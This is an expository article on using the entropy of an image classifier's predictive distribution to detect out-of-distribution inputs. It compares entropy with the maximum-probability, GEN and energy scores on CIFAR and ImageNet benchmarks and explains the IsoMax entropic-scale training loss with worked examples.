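# Entropy of a classifier's predictive distribution as an out-of-distribution score, and what it costs at inference

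## How a classifier's output can flag an unfamiliar input

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Its developers choose the list before training, such as ten kinds of animal and vehicle or a thousand kinds of object. In use, the classifier also receives pictures that fit nothing on the list, and it labels them anyway. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of spotting such pictures so that a person or another system can deal with them. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a skin-lesion classifier that receives a picture of a condition absent from its training data, or a photograph with no lesion.

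The detectors that need the least extra computation use numbers the classifier already produces. One of them calculates entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the labels.

### From picture to probabilities

A long stack of layers first turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features, a summary of the picture that is useful for telling the classes apart. The last layer combines the features into one raw number per class, the logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

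$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier with the classes cat, dog and truck might produce the logits 4, 2 and 1 for a picture. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. These probabilities are the predictive distribution for the picture.

Softmax assigns probabilities that always add up to one across the predefined classes. It rests on what *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls the closed world assumption, that every input belongs to one of those classes. A classifier whose classes are cat, dog and truck must divide 100% among them even when the input is a teapot, because it has no "none of these" class. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, attribute many confident mistakes to this closed design.

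Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because its output depends only on the differences between them. Logits of −6, −8 and −9 give the same 84%, 11% and 4% as before, so a picture with weak evidence for every class can get the same predictive distribution as a clear picture of a cat.

An unfamiliar input such as the teapot sometimes gets a flat distribution, with about a third for each class, but Bendale and Boult found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities for every class. This is partly because the exponential grows so fast that it turns modest differences between logits into lopsided probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the predicted digit received a probability of 91% on average.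 It is also because training rewards a network only for learning features that help it separate its classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane that shares some of the features it learned for that task.

### In-distribution, near and far

In-distribution inputs resemble the training data and belong to one of its classes. For a classifier trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, a new photograph of a truck is in-distribution. A photograph of a bottle is near out-of-distribution (near OOD) because it is the same sort of picture, a single object in a small frame, but bottles are not among the ten classes. A house number is far OOD because it differs in both content and look. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues,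 2023), a widely used benchmark, uses these groupings. Its predecessor, *OpenOOD* (2022), defines near OOD data as differing from the training data only in meaning, and far OOD data as also showing an obvious change of visual domain. A blurry photograph of a dog still counts as in-distribution for a classifier that has a dog class, because only the look has changed.

Zhang and colleagues also define OOD formally: roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none. The split between near and far OOD is less precise. Because ImageNet has so many classes, the benchmark sorts its OOD datasets by how difficult they are for existing detectors rather than by meaning. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) instead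 measures distances between datasets with CLIP, a model that relates images to text. By that measure, images of house numbers are at a middle distance from the CIFAR datasets and far from TinyImageNet. Whether a dataset counts as far therefore depends on which dataset it is compared with, and partly on how distance is measured.

The same few datasets recur throughout this literature:

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
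|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 classes | Training data; near OOD for CIFAR100 |
| CIFAR100 | Photographs of the same size and number, in 100 classes | Training data; near OOD for CIFAR10 |
| SVHN | Digits from street photographs of house numbers | Far OOD for CIFAR; sometimes training data |
| TinyImageNet | A 200-class subset of ImageNet | OOD data for CIFAR |
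| LSUN | Photographs of 10 kinds of scene | OOD data for CIFAR |
| ImageNet | 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes | Large-scale training data |

Two families of network, ResNet and DenseNet, also recur. A ResNet adds each block's input to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. A DenseNet passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block. The number after the name, as in ResNet-34, is the number of layers.

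Older results on TinyImageNet and LSUN call for some caution. Researchers had to shrink or crop the images to fit a CIFAR network, and Zhang and colleagues left the resized versions out of their benchmark because their obvious artifacts make detection trivial. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Macêdo, Ren and colleagues, 2020), which proposed the entropic score, reports tests on resized images from both datasets.

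### A score and a threshold

A detector gives each input a single-number score and compares it with a threshold. If higher scores mean "more familiar", the detector accepts inputs that score at or above the threshold and rejects the rest. The simplest score is the largest class probability, which is 0.84 in the cat example. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) proposed it as a baseline for later methods, and most papers since have used it that way.

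In an invented example, a classifier's maximum probability scores are 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.61 for five familiar pictures, and 0.95, 0.72, 0.58, 0.50 and 0.41 for five unfamiliar ones. A threshold of 0.80 wrongly rejects the familiar picture at 0.61 and wrongly accepts the unfamiliar one at 0.95. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 accepts all five familiar pictures but also accepts the unfamiliar one at 0.72. No threshold gets all ten right, because the unfamiliar picture at 0.95 scores higher than three of the familiar ones.

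In real use, developers don't have the second list, because they can collect familiar pictures and look at their scores but don't know what else will turn up. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold on in-distribution data, or on a separate validation set of OOD data, and using the same threshold for every OOD dataset in the evaluation.

### Measuring a detector

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of familiar inputs that the detector accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it rejects. TNR at 95% TPR is the TNR when the threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Suppose a developer has 20 familiar pictures and sets the threshold just low enough to accept 19 of them. If 32 of 50 unfamiliar pictures score below that threshold, the TNR at 95% TPR is 64%. The false positive rate (FPR) is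 the share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector accepts, which here is 36%.

These definitions treat familiar inputs as the positive class, as Macêdo and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as positive, which changes what "FPR at 95% TPR" measures. Under their convention, it is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in use, as well as some papers that don't specify which one they follow.

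AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves across the full range of scores. *In or Out?* (2023) explains that the area under it equals the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. The ten invented scores form 25 such pairs. The familiar pictures at 0.99 and 0.97 score higher than all five unfamiliar ones, those at 0.93 and 0.88 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.61 scores higher than three. The familiar picture therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Random scores would give 0.5. Swapping which class counts as positive doesn't change the AUROC.

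A detector can have a high AUROC and still be nearly useless at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Suppose that 90 of 100 familiar pictures score above every unfamiliar picture and the other 10 score below every one. The AUROC is 0.90, but accepting 95 familiar pictures requires a threshold below all the unfamiliar pictures' scores. The detector then rejects none of the unfamiliar pictures, so its TNR at 95% TPR is zero. AUROC averages over all familiar inputs, while the TNR at 95% TPR depends on where the lowest-scoring few percent fall.

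The maximum probability baseline can miss many unfamiliar inputs even when its AUROC is high. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested it on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR100, using images of uniform noise as the unfamiliar data. The AUROC was 84.1%, but at a 95% TPR the baseline classified 98.2% of the noise images as familiar (the FPR). It did far better with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR10 and cropped TinyImageNet images as the unfamiliar data. The AUROC there was 95.3%, though the FPR at 95% TPR was still 34.7%.

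A fixed threshold can also work well on one kind of unfamiliar data and badly on another. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector from Liang and colleagues that adjusts each input slightly before scoring it. With one threshold, set to accept 95% of CIFAR10 images, ODIN rejected about 96% of TinyImageNet, 89% of LSUN and only 49% of SVHN. Yet its AUROC on SVHN was 89.9%, which most readers would consider decent.

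### How good the baseline is

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 95% for CIFAR10 against photographs of scenes, 91% for CIFAR100 against the same photographs, and 85% for handwritten digits against letters from computer typefaces. For digits against the noise images that received an average probability of 91%, the AUROC was 90%, because most genuine digits scored even higher. The 91% is meaningless as a measure of confidence, but it is still useful for detection, which only requires ranking the inputs.

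Zhang and colleagues measured lower figures on the harder and cleaner datasets of the 2023 benchmark. The baseline's average AUROC was 88.0% on near OOD data and 90.7% on far OOD data for CIFAR10, and 76.0% and 85.2% for ImageNet. For CIFAR100 it was higher on near OOD data (80.3%) than on far OOD data (77.8%), so far OOD data is not always easier to detect. None of the roughly 40 methods compared performed best on every dataset. Two years later, Li and colleagues still described the maximum probability score as highly competitive, even though their paper argues that the whole approach is misconceived.

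The maximum probability is a post-hoc score, meaning that it can be computed from a trained network without retraining. Other methods change the training itself, for instance by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, classify both maximum probability and entropy as scores that apply at inference, when the trained network is in use. The method of Macêdo and colleagues combines the two approaches by pairing a new training loss with the entropy of the resulting output.

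A post-hoc score still depends heavily on the network's training recipe. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 post-hoc detectors to 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in training recipe. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard recipe, then declined slightly as newer recipes raised accuracy further. No detector was best for all recipes, so a comparison of scores on one network is weak evidence about how they compare on another.

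### Temperature

Dividing every logit by the same positive number, called the temperature T, before softmax changes how peaked the probabilities are. At T = 1, the logits 4, 2 and 1 give 84%, 11% and 4%. Raising T flattens the probabilities to 63%, 23% and 14% at T = 2, and to 39%, 32% and 29% at T = 10. Lowering T to 0.5 gives the top class 98%. Multiplying the logits by 10 is the same as setting T to 0.1.

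Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a short proof that heating a classifier's output never lowers its entropy. Write β for 1/T and H for the entropy. Then

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta \, \mathrm{Var}(z)$$

where Var(z) is the variance of the logits when one draws the class from the predictive distribution. A variance cannot be negative, so entropy can only fall or stay level as β grows, which is to say as the temperature drops. At very high temperatures the distribution approaches an even spread over the classes. At very low ones it approaches certainty in the top class, provided there is no tie. The order of the classes stays the same throughout, so the predicted label and the accuracy do too. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used temperature to correct overconfident networks after training.

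OOD detection depends on how the score ranks inputs, and temperature can change that ranking. Suppose one picture has logits 3, 2 and −10 and another has logits 3, 1 and 1. At T = 1 their largest probabilities are 73% and 79%, so the second looks more familiar. At T = 10 they are 46% and 38%, so the first looks more familiar. (With only two classes, temperature can't reverse the ranking, because the largest probability then depends on a single difference between logits.) In practice, a temperature chosen for calibration has a small effect. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, it raised the baseline's AUROC from 85.2% to 87.6% on far OOD data for ImageNet, and by less than a tenth of a point on near OOD data for CIFAR10.

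## Entropy as a score, and how it differs from the largest probability

The maximum probability score uses only the largest probability in the predictive distribution. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives each of two pictures a 60% probability of being a cat. For the first picture, the other 40% all goes to dog, and for the second, it is spread thinly over the nine remaining classes. Both pictures get a maximum probability score of 0.6. Entropy depends on every probability in the distribution, so it gives the two pictures different scores.

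### Definition and range

The Shannon entropy of a predictive distribution p over N classes is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k \log p_k$$

where a class with probability zero contributes nothing. The quantity −log p measures how surprising it would be if that class turned out to be the right one. It is zero for a class that is certain and large for a class that the classifier has almost ruled out. Entropy is the average surprise, with each class weighted by its own probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Another base would multiply every entropy by the same constant, which doesn't change how inputs rank.

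In the earlier example, the classifier gave a picture 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 4% for truck. The three classes contribute 0.14, 0.25 and 0.13, so the entropy is 0.52 nats. Dog contributes more than cat because −p log p is largest at a probability of about 37% and falls on both sides.

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log N, when all N classes have the same probability. The maximum is 1.10 nats for three classes, 2.30 for ten, 4.61 for a hundred and 6.91 for a thousand. An entropy of 1 nat is therefore close to the maximum for the cat, dog and truck classifier but low for an ImageNet classifier, so a threshold set on one is useless on the other.

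High entropy suggests an unfamiliar input, but detectors usually give higher scores to familiar inputs. Macêdo and colleagues therefore use −H, which they call the entropic score and which ranges from −log N to 0. Their 2021 journal paper correctly describes the score in words as the negative entropy, but its equation 11 mistakenly gives −Σ p log p, which is the entropy itself and is never negative. A programmer who copied the equation and still accepted inputs with high scores would reverse the detector, turning an AUROC of 0.97 into 0.03.

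The entropic score also measures how far a distribution is from flat. Kullback-Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence between p and the flat distribution, which gives every class probability 1/N, equals log N − H. Since log N is fixed for a given classifier, ranking inputs by −H is the same as ranking them by this divergence.

### When the two scores disagree

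With two classes, they never do. If the larger probability is m, the smaller one has to be 1 − m, and the entropy is

$$h(m) = -m\log m - (1-m)\log(1-m)$$

With two classes, the derivative of entropy with respect to the largest probability m is log((1 − m)/m). This is negative whenever m is above one half, so entropy falls as the largest probability rises. Both scores therefore rank inputs in the same order from most to least confident, and they have the same AUROC and the same TNR at 95% TPR.

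With three or more classes, the two scores can rank inputs differently. In the ten-class example, the distribution with 0.6 on one class and 0.4 on another has an entropy of 0.67 nats, while the one with 0.6 on one class and the rest spread evenly over the other nine has 1.55. If the top probability of the spread-out distribution rises from 0.6 to 0.7, its entropy drops to 1.27 nats, still well above 0.67. The picture with the spread-out distribution then ranks as more familiar than the other by maximum probability, but less familiar by entropy.

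Splitting entropy into two terms shows how much room there is for such disagreements:

$$H(p) = h(m) + (1-m)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

The first term depends only on the largest probability, m. In the second term, H_rest is the entropy of the other classes after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. It ranges from 0, when one of those classes has all the remaining probability, to log(N − 1), when the remaining probability is spread evenly among them. Only the second term adds information beyond the maximum probability, and the factor 1 − m shrinks that term as the classifier becomes more confident.

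Suppose a classifier gives two pictures largest probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98. With ten classes, the first has an entropy of at most 0.078 nats and the second at least 0.098, so both scores rank the first as more familiar. With a thousand classes, the first can reach 0.125 nats, so entropy can rank the second as more familiar. Entropy should therefore improve most on the largest probability when there are many classes and the network is not already close to certain. Ordinary training makes networks very confident, and Macêdo and colleagues conclude that on such networks entropy is not significantly better than the maximum probability. They get much larger gains from networks trained with the entropic scale, whose outputs are far less confident.

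The second term is not necessarily larger for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. A partly hidden truck might leave a classifier divided between truck and car, with every other class close to zero. An input that resembles none of the classes has no obvious runner-up, so its leftover probability may be spread across many classes. Entropy is the better score if this is the usual pattern, but the worse one if unfamiliar inputs mostly produce two-way splits. Measurements are needed to determine which is more common.

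### Other entropies

Shannon entropy and the maximum probability are both members of a larger family, the Rényi entropies:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}$$

The order α is a positive number other than 1 that sets how much small probabilities count. A high power makes them negligible, and a power below 1 inflates them. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon entropy. At α = 2 it gives collision entropy, −log Σ p², so called because Σ p² is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution produce the same class. As α goes to infinity, only the top class matters and the formula approaches −log m, which ranks inputs exactly as the maximum probability does.

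Guessing entropy is the average number of guesses needed to find the right class when guessing from the most probable class downwards. The formula multiplies each probability by its rank, so classes far down the list count for more than their probability alone would suggest.

Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, proposed a generalized entropy score that is especially sensitive to small departures from certainty. Sort the probabilities from largest to smallest, write p₍ₖ₎ for the k-th, and add up

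$$G_\gamma(p) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} p_{(k)}^{\gamma}\,\bigl(1-p_{(k)}\bigr)^{\gamma}$$

over the top M classes. The detector uses −G, so that higher again means more familiar. For ImageNet classifiers they set the exponent γ to 0.1 and M to 100 of the 1,000 classes. Their reasoning is that most training losses are lowest when the correct class gets all the probability. Familiar inputs should then come out nearly certain, and even a slight deviation is informative.

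The small exponent magnifies small probabilities. A class with probability 0.001 contributes 0.50 to the sum, while one with probability 0.5 contributes 0.87. In Shannon entropy, those two classes contribute 0.007 and 0.35.

This sensitivity is also why GEN needs to sum over only the top classes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 classes each have a probability of one in a million. Together they hold less than 0.1% of the probability, but including them would add about 226 to the sum, while the top 100 classes can add at most about 63. Random variation in near-zero probabilities could then decide the ranking.

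With γ = 1 and no cut, GEN becomes 1 − Σ p², which ranks inputs the same way as collision entropy. Liu and colleagues show that the negative of any smooth, concave entropy that treats all classes alike measures distance from the uniform distribution. For Shannon entropy, that distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The table applies each formula to the two ten-class distributions from above. The scales differ, so the numbers are only comparable within a row.

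| Measure | Formula | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6, rest even | What it weights most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi entropy, α = ½ | $2\log\sum_k\sqrt{p_k}$ | 0.68 | 1.97 | Small probabilities |
| Shannon entropy | $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$ | 0.67 | 1.55 | Middling probabilities, and small ones to a lesser extent |
| Collision entropy | $-\log\sum_k p_k^2$ | 0.65 | 0.97 | The few largest probabilities |
| Rényi entropy, α → ∞ | $-\log \max_k p_k$ | 0.51 | 0.51 | The largest probability only |
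| Guessing entropy | $\sum_k k\,p_{(k)}$ | 1.40 | 3.00 | Classes far down the ranking |
| GEN, γ = 0.1, M = 10 | $\sum_k p_{(k)}^{\gamma}(1-p_{(k)})^{\gamma}$ | 1.73 | 7.43 | Small probabilities within the top M |

### The energy score

All of these measures start from the probabilities, after softmax has discarded the overall level of the logits. The energy score, which dates from 2020, keeps that level:

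$$E(z) = \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The energy score, the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits, is at least the largest logit and at most log N above it for N classes, so the largest logit mostly determines its value. The logits 4, 2 and 1 give an energy score of 4.17, while −6, −8 and −9 give −5.83, even though both sets produce the same probabilities and therefore the same entropy, 0.52 nats. Liu and colleagues note that the energy score can be read as an unnormalized log density of the data, roughly an estimate of how common such inputs are.

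A little algebra connects energy to the other scores. Because log p for a class is its logit minus E,

$$-\log \max_k p_k = E(z) - \max_k z_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(p) = E(z) - \sum_k p_k z_k$$

For the logits 4, 2 and 1, the average logit, weighted by the probabilities, is 3.65. Subtracting this from the energy, 4.17, gives an entropy of 0.52. Both formulas subtract a logit or an average of logits from the energy, so adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the other two scores.

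Keeping the overall level of the logits helps if unfamiliar inputs produce weak evidence for every class. Their energy score is then low, and the detector catches them even when softmax gives one class a high probability. But Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that the logits also grow with the overall size of the feature vector, so an unfamiliar input with unusually large features can get a high energy score whatever their direction. They suggest that this is why energy does well on near OOD data and less well on far OOD data.

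Energy, entropy and the maximum probability share a weakness that *CORE* (2026) describes as a blind spot of all scores computed from the logits: if an unfamiliar picture produces the same logits as a familiar one classified with high confidence, no formula applied to those logits can tell the two apart.

### Results on small images

In 2020, Macêdo and colleagues compared entropy with the maximum probability on the same ordinarily trained networks. They trained a 100-layer DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet on each of CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and SVHN, and tested each network on three unfamiliar datasets, for 18 comparisons. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR10 and tested on SVHN, switching to entropy raised the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate from 32.2% to 33.2%. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR100 and tested on LSUN, the rate rose from 18.8% to 24.4%, the largest gain in the 18 comparisons.

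Entropy raised the TNR in every comparison and the AUROC in 15. The exceptions were all ResNets trained on SVHN, where the AUROC stayed level once and dropped by 0.1 and 0.2 points in the other two cases. Averaging over the two networks and three unfamiliar datasets gives the following gains, in percentage points:

| Training data | Classes | Gain in TNR at 95% TPR | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
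| SVHN | 10 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 4.0 | 1.7 |

The larger gains on CIFAR100 fit the expectation that entropy adds more when there are more classes. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since SVHN and CIFAR10 both have ten. Even with the largest gain, the detector is still poor, because at 24.4% TNR it accepts about three quarters of the LSUN pictures. The earlier caution about resized images also applies to the TinyImageNet and LSUN results.

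More recent figures for CIFAR10 show an even smaller difference. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), which proposes a new training loss, reports results for both scores under six training methods. With cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, entropy had an AUROC of 86.2% against CIFAR100 and 88.4% against SVHN, compared with 86.1% and 88.2% for the maximum probability. Entropy had the higher AUROC for all six methods on both datasets, by 0.15 to 0.54 percentage points.

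Entropy's advantage over the maximum probability is consistent but tiny compared with the effect of chance in training. Across cross-entropy training runs with different random seeds, the SVHN result had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. In some runs the network labelled house numbers as CIFAR10 objects with high confidence. This removed most of the difference in entropy between familiar and unfamiliar pictures, so switching from the maximum probability to entropy can't fix the problem.

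### Results on ImageNet

Entropy summarizes more probabilities when a network has a thousand classes. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv compared the two scores on ready-made ImageNet classifiers in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (2022), a study of 484 networks. They extended it to 525 in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023). They took unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet-21k, which contains the usual 1,000 classes and many thousands of others. They removed classes that overlap with the known ones, such as "bear" for a classifier trained on "brown bear".

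They then graded the remaining unfamiliar classes by difficulty, separately for each network. They averaged the network's confidence over 150 pictures from each class and sorted the classes by that average. They took groups of 1,000 classes at 11 evenly spaced points, numbered 0 (easiest) to 10 (hardest), and tested the detector on 50 other pictures from each class. When they switched the score to entropy, they repeated the grading with entropy. Otherwise the comparison would have favored entropy, because the pictures would have been chosen for being hard to detect with the maximum probability.

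In most cases, entropy detected unfamiliar classes better than the maximum probability did. The median network did better with entropy at every difficulty level except 7, 8 and 9. However, the difficulty grading was repeated for each score, so the two were tested on different pictures at the same level, and part of any difference may come from the pictures. At level 10, the choice of score or network matters little, since detection is close to chance for nearly all networks. The viceroy butterfly is one class that reaches this level. It closely resembles the monarch butterfly, which is an ImageNet class, and every network in the study labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

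Galil and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 30 times with randomly chosen units switched off. It then averages the 30 sets of probabilities and takes the entropy of the average. This score beat the maximum probability, but at most difficulty levels it was only slightly better than the entropy from a single ordinary run. That suggests part of the benefit comes from using entropy, which doesn't require the 29 extra runs.

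Liu and colleagues give exact figures for fewer networks. They applied the scores to six ImageNet classifiers and four unfamiliar datasets, which include close-up textures, plants and animals, and a set of pictures that an ImageNet network finds especially confusing. BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50-D are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture. ViT, DeiT and Swin are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the four datasets:

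| Network | Maximum probability | Entropy | GEN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.0 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 77.4 |
| RepVGG | 78.0 | 79.0 | 81.3 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50-D | 78.0 | 78.8 | 82.8 | 71.3 |
| ViT | 89.3 | 91.9 | 94.3 | 94.9 |
| DeiT | 79.4 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 72.8 |
| Swin | 87.6 | 89.6 | 91.5 | 87.8 |

Entropy beats the maximum probability on all six networks, by 1.5 points on average, and GEN adds another 2.7 points. Most of the gain from using the full distribution therefore comes from magnifying its small probabilities, which Shannon entropy does only mildly.

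Energy is much less predictable. It scores 5.6 points higher than the maximum probability on ViT but more than 6 points lower on ResNet-50-D and DeiT. Galil and colleagues saw the same pattern with the largest logit, which is closely related to energy. Using the largest logit made detection worse for most of their networks but improved it by 10.6% for their best vision transformer.

When the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, switching from the largest probability to entropy can let in more unfamiliar ones, depending on the network. On ViT, entropy cut the FPR at 95% TPR from 41.9% to 30.4%. But it raised the FPR from 78.7% to 80.9% on BiT and from 70.8% to 71.8% on RepVGG, although the AUROC improved on both. GEN did no better than entropy on BiT, with an FPR of 81.0%.

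GEN also has two settings to choose, and Liu and colleagues studied how they affect performance on the same unfamiliar datasets used in the main results. They acknowledge that this kind of evaluation doesn't suit real applications. As a check, they tested GEN on two more collections of scene photographs, and it still led the post-hoc scores that need no training data by about one point.

Scores that use the training data can perform far better. ViM, which combines energy with a measure of how far an input's features deviate from the main directions of the training features, reached an average AUROC of 90.5% on BiT, ten points above GEN. The gap was smaller on Swin, where ViM reached 94.1% and GEN 91.5%. Entropy-type scores can also benefit from the training data. Clipping unusually large feature values at a limit set on the training data before calculating GEN raised its AUROC on RepVGG from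 81.3% to 86.3%, but made almost no difference on Swin.

### Entropy among many scores

Entropy can beat the maximum probability and still not be the best score available. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores in a paper first posted in November 2025 and since revised. The scores included Shannon entropy (under the name predictive entropy), Rényi, guessing and collision entropy, GEN and energy. Their main networks were VGG-13 (a plain convolutional network) and a vision transformer. They trained these on CIFAR10, CIFAR100, a 20-class version of CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, with five random seeds for each combination of network and training method.

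Their method differs from a table of average AUROCs in two ways. They compared unfamiliar inputs only with familiar ones the network had labelled correctly, so that flagging ordinary mistakes didn't improve a score's results. They also ranked the scores for each condition and used statistical tests to find the group indistinguishable from the best, rather than naming a single winner. The rankings rest on risk-coverage curves, which track the errors among accepted inputs as the classifier accepts more of them.

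GEN and the maximum probability were among the best scores for detecting the network's own mistakes on familiar data, but the best scores were different for unfamiliar data. On VGG-13, energy and the largest logit were most consistently the best for near OOD data, and scores that compare features with class directions or decision boundaries did best as the data became less familiar. On the vision transformer, no family of scores was clearly best for near OOD data, and scores based on how well the main directions of the training features can reconstruct an input did well on less familiar data.

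None of the four plain entropies won repeatedly on unfamiliar data. Guessing entropy was in a winning group for far OOD data on the vision transformer trained on TinyImageNet. Predictive entropy was also in a winning group on the vision transformer, but dropped out when the researchers improved competing scores by filtering the features first. These results are compatible with the ImageNet findings, since a score can beat the maximum probability by a point or two and still trail the best of 22 scores. The networks and the measure of success also differed.

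Recent benchmarks often test GEN rather than plain entropy. *TriScore* (October 2026), for example, compares its detector with 15 post-hoc scores, including the maximum probability, the largest logit, energy and GEN, but not Shannon entropy. In the benchmarks of *CORE*, scores computed from the logits varied less in performance across network architectures than other groups of scores, which is a practical advantage for anyone who can't test every detector on their own network.

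## Training with the entropic scale and removing it for inference

Entropy adds little on ordinary networks because their predictions are overconfident. Macêdo and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the training loss, so they changed the loss to use logits computed from distances. During training they also multiplied those logits by a constant, the entropic scale, which they removed for inference.

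### Why cross-entropy drives entropy down

For a training image whose correct class is k, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_k. The loss is zero only when the correct class has all the probability, which makes the entropy zero too. A loss slightly above zero still means low entropy, since at a loss of 0.01 the correct class has 99% of the probability.

A network can keep lowering this loss after it has learned to classify a picture correctly. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) explains why by splitting the vector of logits into a direction and a length. The direction alone determines the predicted class. Once the prediction is correct, lengthening the vector raises that class's probability and reduces the loss without changing the prediction. If the picture with logits 4, 2 and 1 really is a cat, doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 cuts the loss from 0.17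 to 0.02 and the entropy from 0.52 to 0.11 nats.

The same weights produce the logits of unfamiliar pictures, so those logits tend to grow as well. The usual last layer makes this worse because it computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The logit keeps growing as the features move further in the direction of its weights, so features far from anything in the training data can get a near-certain prediction.

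### The IsoMax loss

Macêdo and colleagues replaced the last layer and its loss with what they call the isotropy maximization loss, or IsoMax. "Isotropy" here means that the logits depend only on distances, so that no direction in feature space has a special role. For each training picture x:

1. The network computes the features f(x), as usual.
2. The last layer holds one prototype c_j for each class, a point in the same space as the features. Gradient descent adjusts the prototypes along with all the other weights.
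3. The layer measures the Euclidean distance from the features to every prototype, D_j = ‖f(x) − c_j‖, without squaring it.
4. It multiplies each distance by −E, where E is the entropic scale, usually 10. The results are the training logits.
5. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{-E\,D_k}}{\sum_j e^{-E\,D_j}}$$

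At inference the scale disappears, and the probabilities are

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-D_i}}{\sum_j e^{-D_j}}$$

Removing the entropic scale for inference flattens the predicted probabilities but doesn't change which prototype is nearest, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same. The detector then computes the entropy of the flatter probabilities.

Using plain rather than squared distances limits how much more probable one class can be than another at inference, however far away the features are. By the triangle inequality, the distances from any point to two prototypes can't differ by more than the distance between the prototypes. The difference between two squared distances has no such limit, because it is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the formula of the ordinary last layer. Macêdo and colleagues give this equivalence as one reason to avoid squaring. They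 also found training with squared distances less stable, and detection worse in the cases where training succeeded.

All prototypes start at the origin, so each image is equally far from every prototype and the first predictions are uniform across classes, whatever the scale. Starting the prototypes at random values, as is common elsewhere, sometimes improved detection and sometimes worsened it.

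The IsoMax code computes the softmax and then the logarithm, whereas deep learning libraries normally compute both in a single operation. Macêdo (2022), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses*, the doctoral thesis that followed the papers, compared the two versions on a DenseNet after one pass through the CIFAR10 training set. With separate operations, the mean entropy on test pictures was 98% of the maximum and the accuracy was 53.3%, compared with 63% and 49.1% for the combined operation. The two versions are mathematically identical, so the difference presumably starts with rounding. The thesis reports one deterministic run of each, so it's unclear how much of the gap would persist over many runs. Anyone who reimplements the loss with a library's standard cross-entropy function may still get different results from the published ones.

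### A worked example

Suppose there are ten classes, and a training picture's features lie exactly on the correct class's prototype and at distance 1 from the other nine. With an entropic scale of 10, the correct class has a logit of 0 and the others have −10. The exponentials sum to 1 + 9 × 0.000045, so the correct class gets a probability of 0.9996. The loss is 0.0004 and the entropy is about 0.0045 nats.

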